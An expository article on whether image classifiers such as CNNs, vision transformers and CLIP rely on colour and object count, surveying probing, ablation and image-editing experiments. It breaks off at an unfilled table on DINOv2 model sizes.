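# Counting and colour as interpretable concepts for object recognition in vision models

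## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on colour or number?

An image classifier is a program that names the kind of object in a picture, such as "banana" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to link pictures to names from many examples. A photograph of five bananas has many properties that could help a network name it, such as their curved outline, smooth skin, yellow colour and number, and the answer "banana" does not show which of these the network used.

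An image classifier *relies* on a concept such as colour or number to the extent that its class predictions depend causally on that concept. This is a stronger claim than that the network contains information about the concept. Colour and number are convenient to study because people can measure and change them. Researchers test whether the vectors (lists of numbers) inside a network carry information about colour and number, whether that information can be removed, and whether removing it changes how the network classifies objects.

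### From a picture to a label

A vision encoder is the network that turns an image into vectors before a classifier or language model uses them. Many encoders follow the design of the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network first cuts the image into square patches. If the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 16 pixels wide, there are 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A learned matrix maps each patch to a vector, and the network adds to it a learned vector for the patch's position. The sequence of patch vectors also includes one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

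The sequence then passes through a stack of layers: 12 in the base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 32 in the largest. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, every vector receives a weighted sum of information from the whole sequence, and several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In the other step, a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each vector separately. Leaving out a normalisation term, a layer computes

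z′ = z + attention(z), and then z_new = z′ + MLP(z′).

After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the whole image. Because every step adds to the existing vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to trace the contributions to individual attention heads, some of which they labelled "Colors" and "Counting".

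Each patch contains colour values from the start. A patch tends to show only a fragment of one object, so the number of objects is usually not present in any single patch, and the network can compute it only by combining patches.

There are two common ways to get a label from the final vector v. A trained classifier learns a weight vector w_c for each class c, scores the class as w_c · v plus a constant, and chooses the class with the highest score. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled training images for the classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and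 lowers it for the other N² − N combinations of image and text. To classify an image, one writes a description of each class, such as "A photo of a banana.", and chooses the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. The best CLIP model of 2021 labelled 76.2% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Radford and colleagues note that zero-shot classification still uses a linear classifier, whose weights (the class vectors) come from the text encoder. Suppose that some direction in the vector space represents colour. If all the class vectors have the same component along that direction, colour raises or lowers every class's score by the same amount and does not change their ranking. At this last step, colour can therefore affect the label only if the class vectors differ along the colour direction. Colour could also influence the computation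 in earlier layers, for example by helping to separate an object from its background, and leave little trace in the final vector.

### Readable, isolable, used

Consider a classifier with only two inputs. Feature x₁ is 1 for an elongated fruit and 0 for a round one. Feature x₂ is 1 for a yellow fruit and 0 for a green one. The classifier computes

s = 2·x₁ + 0·x₂ − 1

and answers "banana" when s is above zero. A yellow banana and a green banana both score 1, while a lemon and a lime both score −1, so all four answers are right. Anyone who inspects the inputs can read the colour without error, because x₂ is the colour. But its weight is zero, and no change to x₂ can alter an answer. Colour is perfectly readable and wholly unused.

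With a weight of 0.5 on x₂, the yellow banana would score 1.5 and the lemon −0.5. Colour would now affect the scores without changing any label, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal its effect.

In real networks, researchers test whether a concept is readable by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's internal vectors. The network itself stays frozen. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(W·h + b), where h is a vector from some layer, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into a prediction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe may succeed by using information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, and that it may fail because it is too weak. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the difficulty to training the probe separately, after the network has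 been trained, in a step that doesn't involve the network's original task.

The problem is acute for colour. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and probed two older networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, before any training. The probes decoded colour perfectly from both. Training the networks on shape or texture alone made colour harder to decode, but probes still recovered it above chance. A successful colour probe on a trained encoder is therefore weak evidence that colour was useful for the encoder's task. Belinkov accordingly discusses comparisons with randomised networks, and with probes trained on random labels, which can succeed only by memorising.

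Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found something similar for language. They trained sentence encoders on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes predicted tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder design trained on data with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with.

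A network can also use vectors from which a probe predicts the concept poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. They then copied internal vectors from an image with two objects into an image with one, at the same layer and position. In the middle layers, copying the vector of an object that was present in both images changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes predicted the total poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes predicted the total from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors did not change the answer. The study used one network, artificial images and a task where the count is itself the answer, so the result has no bearing on how much count matters for naming objects. It does show that a probe can be a poor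 guide to where a network uses a concept.

A concept is *isolable* if one can change or remove it without disturbing other concepts. A readable concept may not be isolable. Suppose the toy classifier receives its two features mixed together, as h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂. Colour is still readable as h₂, and shape as h₁ − h₂. The classifier computes s = 2·(h₁ − h₂) − 1, so colour cancels out and the scores are the same as before. Now suppose a researcher tries to remove colour by setting h₂ to zero.

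| Fruit | (h₁, h₂) | Score | Score after setting h₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Green banana | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Lemon | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Lime | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The lemon becomes a "banana", and accuracy falls from four out of four to three out of four, even though the classifier did not use colour. This happens because colour raises both h₁ and h₂, but the researcher corrected only one of them. Subtracting x₂ from both would have removed colour and left every label unchanged. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) draws this distinction for deep vision networks, with one direction for reading a concept from a patch vector and a different one for writing it. The reading direction shows where in the image the concept is present, but the writing direction is needed to find out how a prediction responds to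 more or less of it.

Researchers have tried to isolate a concept in a real encoder in several ways. Some switch off particular attention heads. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A third method, linear erasure, edits the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the concept.

### Ablation

To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers replace the component's output and compare the predictions before and after. This is *ablation*. Writing A(x) for the output of component A on image x, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common versions as follows:

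- zero ablation replaces A(x) with zero;
- mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A over a reference set of inputs;
- resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′), the output for another input x′ drawn at random.

All three delete the information A(x) carried about the particular image, but the value they put in its place can itself distort the output, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A value taken from a photograph of a red car may push the later layers towards "car". A zero may never have occurred there in training, so the later layers receive a combination of inputs they were not trained to handle. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was more aggressive in practice, since a reduced model needed more of its components to keep working when the missing ones were replaced with zeros rather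 than averages.

Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement value can matter. For each component of the language model GPT-2-small, they searched for the constant value that did the least damage on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, this constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from the replacement value. These proportions may not hold for a vision encoder, but any experiment that switches off a "colour" component has the same problem.

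A small drop in accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because an ablation may remove only part of a component's effect. Gandelsman and colleagues took what all the MLPs in a large CLIP encoder add directly to the final vector and replaced it with its average over ImageNet. Zero-shot accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%, but the ablation left in place any effect the MLPs have through later attention layers.

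### Which colour, and how many of what?

"Colour" can mean visible colour, which is the colour present in the image, or canonical colour, which is the colour typical of a kind of object, whatever the image shows. An unripe banana's visible colour is green, but its canonical colour is yellow. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) uses this distinction and tests whether probes can still decode the canonical colour when the images are grey.

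A network can use visible colour as evidence for "banana" before it has recognised anything, whereas canonical colour may become available only once the network has in effect recognised the banana. A probe that decodes canonical yellow from a grey photograph may therefore be picking up the object's identity, and a researcher who removes canonical colour may also remove some of that identity.

Number is similarly ambiguous. It can mean object count, the number of separate objects in the image, or part count, the number of parts of one object. ImageNet has separate classes for unicycles and tricycles. A typical photograph of either shows one vehicle, so the object count is the same, but the number of wheels differs. A network could lose all information about object count and still separate these two classes. People would also disagree about the object count in some images, such as a photograph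 of a bunch of bananas.

### Why compare these two concepts?

Colour distinguishes some classes, as it does lemons from limes, but is arbitrary for others, such as cars. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) used such differences to build separate subsets of ImageNet for shape, texture and colour. The shape subset contains classes that seemed intuitively to depend on shape, such as vehicles, so the grouping reflects human judgement. It doesn't prove what a network uses, but it suggests which classes to test. If a network relies on colour, removing colour should most impair its recognition of *diagnostic classes*, those that colour helps to distinguish from their likely alternatives.

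Very few class names specify the number of objects, so a picture of one strawberry and a picture of forty both belong to the class "strawberry". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the people who checked the benchmark's images were encouraged to accept them regardless of the number of objects. In a later analysis, the average class had 1.61 instances of its object per image. Count can still help a network predict the label if photographers tend to show certain objects in groups. Fruit often appears in heaps and sled dogs in teams, so a large count makes some labels more likely even though it isn't part of their meaning.

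Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) would call this a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Their best-known example is a classifier that does well on cows in pastures but fails on cows elsewhere, because it learned to use grass as a predictor of "cow". Such shortcuts can be strong. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) showed that a harmful incidental feature alone is enough to make ImageNet classifiers predict a class.

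Relying on object count would usually be a fault, while relying on colour may be sound or faulty, depending on the class and where the images come from. For example, yellow is good evidence for a school bus in the United States but much weaker evidence in countries that paint their school buses differently.

Ordinary test accuracy does not show whether a classifier has learned a shortcut or a sound rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate stars from moons, using images in which each shape always appeared in the same two corners. Rules based on shape, location and the number of white pixels would each succeed on similar images. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's performance fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. Testing for reliance on colour or count likewise requires images that break the usual pattern, such as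 a grey lemon or a sled dog on its own.

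## What happens to recognition when colour or number is changed in the image?

Editing the photograph, rather than the network, is the most direct way to break the usual pattern of colour or number. Researchers compare classification accuracy on the same images with and without a cue such as colour. The test needs no access to the network's internal vectors, so it also works on people. Several studies have tested colour this way, but there is very little evidence on number.

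### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much accuracy networks lose when an image loses its shape, texture or colour. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, scans an image with small learned filters. In an influential 2019 experiment, Geirhos and others had shown CNNs images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the networks mostly chose the class of the texture. Burgert and colleagues object that this design ignores colour, and that a network may favour a cue in a conflict because it is conspicuous, without needing it in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed cues using these edits:

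- Patch Shuffle cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape).
- A bilateral filter smooths fine surface detail but keeps strong edges, which reduces texture.
- Grayscale conversion removes colour and keeps brightness.

Twenty people and twelve networks classified 50 images from each of 16 everyday categories. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table shows relative accuracy (accuracy on the edited images divided by accuracy on the originals) for people and some of the networks.

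| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN), basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN), modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (small CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
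| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Grayscale was the least harmful of the four edits for eleven of the twelve networks. The type of network did not determine how much colour mattered. The four transformers kept between 94.1% and 98.4% of their accuracy on grayscale images, and the CNNs kept between 85.9% and 98.7%. A modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed, but made little difference to the share it kept when colour was removed. Across all four edits, CLIP's results were the closest to those of humans.

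Two features of this experiment probably make colour look less important than it is. The researchers chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the images were easy. The categories were also broad, so if grayscale made a network mistake one breed of dog for another, its answer still counted as correct.

In a second analysis, Burgert and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the broad categories, and compared a ResNet-50's relative accuracy on each class under the different edits. The network relied more on local shape than on colour in 94.2% of classes, and more on texture than on colour in 77.6%. The classes where it relied unusually strongly on colour included sunglasses, ladles and coffee pots, which people would not think of as having a typical colour.

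These percentages depend on how strong each edit is. By the researchers' measures, a 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of an image's shape information, while the bilateral filter left about half of the texture. In most classes, removing part of the texture did more harm than removing all of the colour with grayscale, which strengthens the case that colour is the weaker cue. But the filter also removed about a fifth of the shape information, so some of the harm attributed to texture may be due to shape.

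The researchers also suppressed two cues at once on standard photograph collections. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained and close to chance when only colour remained. Colour alone is therefore rarely enough to identify an object, though it can help to decide between candidates when shape and texture are not enough. The balance was different for medical images, where converting to grayscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets that were originally in colour.

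### Which classes lose most without colour

Earlier studies had found that a small average loss can hide very large losses in particular classes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues converted ImageNet's validation images to grayscale, classified them again with GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014, and reported the change for groups of related classes. The score fell by 60 percentage points for fruits, 43 for vegetables and 67 for dishes, and the network often mistook the food for tableware, cookware or fungus. The score fell by only 3 points for wheeled vehicles and buildings, and did not fall for seats and electronic equipment.

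Some manufactured objects were exceptions. Recognition fell by 84 points for lifeboats, 58 for tennis balls and 42 for lipsticks. Alsallakh and colleagues found that these classes appeared in particular colours in the training images, whereas most other manufactured objects varied widely in colour. They suggest that a network is forced to find features that do not depend on colour only when the training images vary in colour. This would explain why recognition fell for tennis balls, even though the network could have used their distinctive shape.

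Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the colours with wrong ones by exchanging the red, green and blue values of every pixel in two ways. For example, one exchange turns a school-bus yellow with red, green and blue values of (240, 190, 20) into a violet, (190, 20, 240), and the other turns it into a turquoise, (20, 240, 190). The researchers applied both exchanges to the images that VGG16, another CNN, had classified correctly, and counted how many kept their label.

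Only 8.3% of the school buses were still recognised after the colour change, compared with 83.3% of the minivans, which come in many colours. The samples were small, at 42 school buses and 21 minivans. School buses belong to the group of wheeled vehicles, which lost only 3 points in the grayscale study, so a group average can hide a class that depends on colour. Across ImageNet, 80 of the 1,000 classes lost at least three quarters of their correct labels.

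Foods again did badly: no pot pie or French loaf kept its label, and only 1.4% of oranges did. But more than half of the 19 most affected classes were dog breeds, such as the redbone and the Rottweiler. Dog breeds resemble each other in shape, so coat colour may be what distinguishes them. The 16-category experiment could not have detected this effect on dog breeds.

At the other extreme, zebras and electric fans kept all their labels. Exchanging channels doesn't change grey pixels, whose three values are equal, so a zebra stays black and white. Its result therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores colour in zebras. The same applies to the Weimaraner, a grey dog that kept 96.6% of its labels. *The Shape of Events* (2026) rotates the hue of ImageNet images in steps of 36 degrees and tests nine models at each step. This more gradual edit can separate the effect of a slight colour shift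 from that of a drastic one, but it also leaves greys unchanged.

Models trained on captions can make similar mistakes. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested zero-shot classification by an older CLIP model on pictures of 37 kinds of produce. Accuracy was 81.0% on the standard test images and 51.3% on pictures found by searching the web for phrases such as "purple lemon". A yellow aubergine shifted the model's prediction towards "lemon". The paper attributes the 30-point fall to colour alone, but some of it could come from differences in style, background or quality, because the web pictures are not recoloured copies of the test images.

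### Is the colour informative or just unfamiliar?

A network might fail to recognise a violet bus because it relies on yellow to identify buses, or because violet buses are so unlike its training images that its computations go wrong. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) provides some evidence on this question. It uses a design borrowed from psychology to compare images in their original colours, in grayscale, and in wrong colours produced by swapping colour channels.

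The researchers first trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, from scratch on several datasets. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy was 92.0% in the original colours, 16.9% in grayscale and 9.7% in wrong colours. On STL-10, which has only ten classes, the figures were 70.3%, 64.1% and 52.5%. Different network designs gave similar patterns, so the researchers concluded that dependence on colour is determined more by the dataset than by the architecture.

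They then took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on each dataset in two ways. The first used images in their original colours. The second used images with colours varied and channels swapped at random, then images in their original colours.

| Dataset | Original-colour training: original / grayscale / wrong colours | Varied-colour training: original / grayscale / wrong colours |
|---|---|---|
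| Flowers (102 kinds) | 97.4% / 64.8% / 56.3% | 97.2% / 85.4% / 96.2% |
| Birds (200 species) | 77.4% / 31.0% / 17.6% | 71.5% / 45.4% / 69.9% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 88.5% / 72.1% / 61.6% | 87.2% / 77.7% / 85.8% |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 88.1% / 80.6% / 73.5% | 87.2% / 84.0% / 85.2% |

After varied-colour training, wrong colours barely reduced accuracy, even for birds, so the task evidently does not require the correct hues. But the second network may have learned different features from the first, so its success doesn't prove that the first failed only because the colours were unfamiliar. Accuracy on grayscale images stayed lower, possibly because grayscale can merge differently coloured areas that exchanging channels usually keeps distinct, or because the varied-colour training did not deliberately include full grayscale.

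The results for flowers also conflict with the 2025 study, in which Burgert and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the same flower dataset, among others, and found only minor losses in grayscale. Singh and colleagues found a drop of more than 30 points. The studies used networks of different sizes and different fine-tuning settings, and neither group tested which difference caused the conflict. In both studies, networks trained from scratch depended more on colour than networks pretrained on ImageNet. How much a classifier relies on colour therefore depends on the particular trained network, and a figure for one ResNet may not hold for another.

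Grayscale may affect CLIP less because its training pictures came from the internet, where black-and-white photographs are common. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared CLIP's vectors for artworks with its vectors for grayscale copies. The average cosine similarity was about 0.90, which the paper describes as a small displacement. Judging whether it is small also requires knowing the typical similarity between two different artworks. Even a small displacement can change the label of an image that lies between two classes.

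### Changing the number of objects

The equivalent test for number would add, delete or duplicate objects without changing the class. A researcher could delete all but one dog from a photograph of a sled team, keep the snow and the harness, and check whether the network still classifies the image as "dog sled". A brief search found no published study that isolates the effect of object count on classification in this way, although one may exist.

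The closest evidence comes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more than a fifth of the images contain two or more objects from ImageNet classes, and measured how accurately models label these images. A model may do worse on them for a reason unrelated to number. If a picture shows a dog and a tennis ball and its official label is "tennis ball", the answer "dog" counts as an error. The study therefore also computed a score that accepts the label of any object in the image. It compared different photographs without varying the count within a scene, so it cannot show whether adding a second dog makes a model more or less likely to answer "dog".

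Count is harder to edit than colour because other quantities have to change with it. Suppose an image contains n objects of average area a, spread over a region of area H. Their total area A and their density d are

A = n · a and d = n / H.

Changing the number of objects in an image also changes either the size of each object or the total area they cover, and either their spacing or the area over which they are spread. Suppose a 224-by-224-pixel image contains one strawberry that covers 8,000 pixels. Four strawberries of the same size would cover 32,000 pixels, or 64% of the image. Keeping the total at 8,000 pixels would shrink each strawberry to 2,000, or about eight of a vision transformer's 16-by-16-pixel patches instead of 31. The first edit adds strawberry-coloured surface, and the second removes detail from each fruit. Either could change the classification even if the encoder holds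 no information about number. Crowding can also affect recognition, because objects placed close together hide parts of each other and their outlines become harder to separate.

Researchers could partly control for this by adding images of a single strawberry. One of 32,000 pixels would match the total area of the four large strawberries, and one of 2,000 pixels would match the size of each of the four small ones. An effect of count should appear in both comparisons. Density and crowding would still differ, so researchers would also have to vary the spacing between objects.

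Editing an image can also leave traces. Deleting an object requires inventing the background behind it, and pasted copies are identical to each other. *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026), which concerns training data for counting models, accepts an edited image only if every object stays in its place, none has disappeared, split, merged or been duplicated, and no new one has appeared in the background, with special attention to the borders. These checks are meant to keep the count constant. A test that changes the count would need them for every object except the ones it intends to add or delete. It would also need a control image in which the same software repaints a piece of empty background.

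Number also can't be removed from an image the way converting to grayscale removes colour. A banana can still be shown without colour, but any photograph that shows a banana shows at least one. An edit can, however, set the count to one in every image, so that it no longer distinguishes them.

### What an edited image cannot settle

An edit meant to remove only colour can also remove edges. Singh and colleagues compute a pixel's grey level as 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. With this formula, a red strawberry pixel of (200, 40, 40) has a grey level of 86 and a green leaf pixel of (40, 120, 30) has one of 85, so the edge between fruit and leaf, which is obvious in colour, almost vanishes. If a network no longer recognises the strawberry, it may have relied on the red as evidence for "strawberry" or on the contrast between red and green to find the outline. The shape measures of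 Burgert and colleagues could not detect this loss, because they are calculated on images that are already grey.

An edit can also add something to the image that lowers accuracy. To test this for Patch Shuffle, the same researchers left the image in order and drew only the grid lines that shuffling produces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy, although nearly all of the picture was intact. With shuffling, it kept 7%, so the lines explained a large part of the effect, but not all of it. Grayscale adds no lines, but some of the fall in accuracy may likewise occur because the image is unusual.

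A small fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. Colour and shape may each be enough to identify a banana, in which case removing one would change few labels even if the network normally uses both.

These edits remove visible colour from the input, and so from every later step at once, which means they can't show whether colour mattered in an early layer or in the final vector. They may also leave an internal colour concept in place. Chen and colleagues found that probes could still decode the object class from an encoder's vectors for grayscale images, though less accurately than for colour ones. Later layers could therefore still use an object's canonical colour when the image is grey.

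## Where does a vision encoder hold colour?

Before researchers can remove colour inside an encoder, rather than in the photograph, they have to find where the encoder holds it. They first looked in single neurons of convolutional networks. A neuron here is one learned filter, which the network applies at every position in the image. Its output, or activation, is high where the image matches the filter's pattern. More recently, researchers have trained probes on the full vectors of newer encoders to test whether colour can be read from them even when the image is grey.

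### Colour-selective neurons

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, a CNN with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most strongly, giving more weight to those with higher activations. The average keeps a colour that the patches share, while differing colours blend into grey.

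The colour selectivity index measures how far this average picture departs from grey. Each of its pixels is a point in a space with one axis for brightness, b, and two for colour. If v is the direction in which the pixels vary most, the index is

α = (1/90) · arccos( b · v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) ),

with the angle in degrees. A neuron whose average picture varies only in brightness scores 0, and one whose picture varies only in colour scores 1. An angle of 45 degrees gives 0.5.

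By this measure, 40% of the neurons in the first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers. But the deeper layers have more neurons, so the number of colour-selective neurons rose from about 38 of 96 in the first layer to roughly 100 of 512 in each of the last three. Selectivity for object classes increased with depth. It was absent from the shallow layers, but more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer responded most strongly to patches from fewer than about 40 of the 1,000 classes.

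*Network Dissection* (2017) found a similar order in AlexNet, where detectors for colour and texture dominated the first two layers and more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. Almost no colour detectors appeared in a network trained on greyscale images.

Rafegas and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which they converted a subset of ImageNet to grayscale. VGG-M's top-1 error (the share of images for which its first answer is wrong) rose from 27.50% to 51.12%, and its top-5 error (the share for which the correct class is missing from its five best guesses) rose from 10.14% to 26.37%. They concluded that colour is "entangled at all levels" of the network and important for recognition. VGG-M does much worse without colour in the image, but the test doesn't show that the colour-selective neurons are responsible, because grayscale changes the input to every neuron.

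The share of colour-selective neurons depends heavily on how one measures it. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, subtracted each neuron's average activation on grayscale images from its average on the same images in colour. They called a neuron colour-sensitive if the difference was more than twice the standard deviation for its layer. In VGG-19, a deeper CNN, 7.1% of neurons in each layer passed, with small variations. But this threshold adjusts to the layer, so if a layer's differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 5% of its neurons would pass however large the differences were. Averaging over images can also hide a neuron that responds more to red objects and less to green ones, since the two effects cancel.

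Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, compares these results with a later estimate by Rafegas and others that 32% of VGG-M's neurons are colour-selective. He suggests that Engilberge and colleagues found fewer because their test images showed classes such as planes and sheep, which colour does little to identify. He also objects to computing the index from average patches, because this assumes that the neuron responds to the patches' colour, and a bias in the dataset can distort the result. For example, a neuron that responded only to the outline of a lemon would have a yellow average patch because most lemons in the photographs are yellow.

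In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) took the training patch that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, and divided it into segments by colour. They then changed the colour of one segment at a time, keeping its pattern of light and dark, and measured how the neuron's response changed. The response to colour peaked again in the last convolutional layer of all three networks, rather than simply declining with depth. Some deep neurons preferred up to three hues, each in a different part of the patch. A segment in the wrong hue often activated a neuron less than the same segment in grey, and the networks were least accurate when hues were about 90 degrees away from the original.

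Early layers separate colour from brightness more cleanly than deeper layers do. AlexNet's early layers have two parallel streams because its designers split the network between two processors. Flachot examined 35 trained copies, and in 32 of them one stream specialised in colour and the other in brightness more than chance would produce. For higher layers, Flachot cites work by Taylor and Xu in which the internal arrangement of colours depended on the object's shape. A researcher who wanted to delete colour there might need a different edit for each shape.

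CLIP is a more complicated case because it also learned to read. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) showed CLIP colour words in letters of a different colour on a white background, and asked for the colour of the letters. CLIP chose the written word in 81.1% of the images and the colour of the letters in only 16.7%. They then analysed the convolutional version of its image encoder and found a slightly smaller share of colour-selective neurons than in networks trained only to recognise objects. Some neurons responded to both a colour and its written name, so switching off a "red" neuron in CLIP could affect its response to the word "red" as well as to red surfaces. CLIP also rarely chose white, grey or black when another colour was present, so an edit based on the colour names it chooses might miss those three.

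### Switching selective neurons off

Ablating a network's colour-selective neurons and measuring classification accuracy would directly test whether the network needs them. A limited search found no study that had done this. Experiments on other kinds of selective neuron give some idea of what to expect.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) ablated a neuron selective for beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but recognition of the classes related to beds became much worse. If colour-selective neurons behave similarly, an average over all classes could hide most of their effect, and researchers would need to check classes that colour helps identify, such as lemons and school buses.

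*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating the most class-selective neurons in a trained ResNet-50 harmed overall accuracy less than ablating neurons at random. This may be because a neuron that serves only a few classes contributes little to accuracy averaged over a thousand classes. The result also means that a high selectivity index doesn't indicate how much the network as a whole depends on a neuron.

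Colour-selective neurons in the first layers could matter more, because many classes share them. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which ablating shallow filters selective for edge orientation did more harm than ablating unselective ones. It also describes experiments in which ablating two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate ablations combined. Neurons can evidently compensate for one another, so ablating colour-selective neurons one at a time would probably underestimate their joint importance.

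*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* zeroed the activations of all face-selective or all scene-selective neurons in seven layers of a network, then measured ImageNet accuracy again without retraining. This procedure would also suit colour, but it would need a control that ablates the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

Even then, the ablation would remove more than colour. Engilberge and colleagues found a deep neuron whose strongest activations all came from yellow buses, and Rafegas and colleagues found one for red mushrooms. Ablating the bus neuron would remove information about buses as well as yellow, so if the network then missed more school buses, the loss of colour might not be the cause.

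### Canonical colour in grey images

In a September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues moved from single neurons to whole vectors, and from visible colour to canonical colour, the colour an object typically has. They tested whether a probe could identify yellow as the colour of bananas from a grey photograph of one.

The researchers assembled 708 classes of object, each with one of ten canonical colours, and aimed for five images per class. Most of the added colour labels came from Wikidata, where so many entries were Pokémon characters that the researchers capped these at 50 classes. White was the most common colour, with 99 classes. The baseline is therefore 99/708 = 13.98%, the share of classes a probe would get right by always answering "white".

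A lemon is lighter than an aubergine even in a black-and-white photograph, so brightness can hint at colour. After converting the images to grayscale, the researchers applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's brightness values over the whole range so that a pale object no longer stands out by being pale overall. They passed the images through five frozen encoders and averaged the patch vectors at each layer. A linear probe then predicted the object's canonical colour from the average.

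The researchers split the classes into five groups, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, so a probe tested on bananas had not been trained on any. To succeed, it had to use something that grey bananas share with other yellow things, such as lemons and daffodils. If it had been trained on some photographs of bananas and tested on others, it could have learned a separate colour for each class, such as yellow for bananas.

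The table gives the accuracy at each encoder's best layer and the fall from the same test with colour images.

| Encoder | How it learned | Accuracy on grey images | Fall from colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | images with captions | 41.5% | 34.9 points |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 42.4% | 39.5 points |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 43.8% | 32.8 points |
| ViT-MAE | reconstructing hidden patches | 40.3% | 35.3 points |
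| Swin-V2 | transformer that works in stages | 40.2% | 37.1 points |

All five are about three times the baseline. The differences between encoders are too small to rank them, since the 95% confidence interval for DINOv2 alone runs from 37.0% to 50.7%. Training on captions gave CLIP no clear advantage, so an encoder does not seem to need language to make canonical colour readable. The large falls show that most of a probe's success on ordinary photographs comes from visible colour.

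Larger encoders did better. The researchers tested four sizes of DINOv2, with these results:

| Parameters | Colour | Grey | Grey, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
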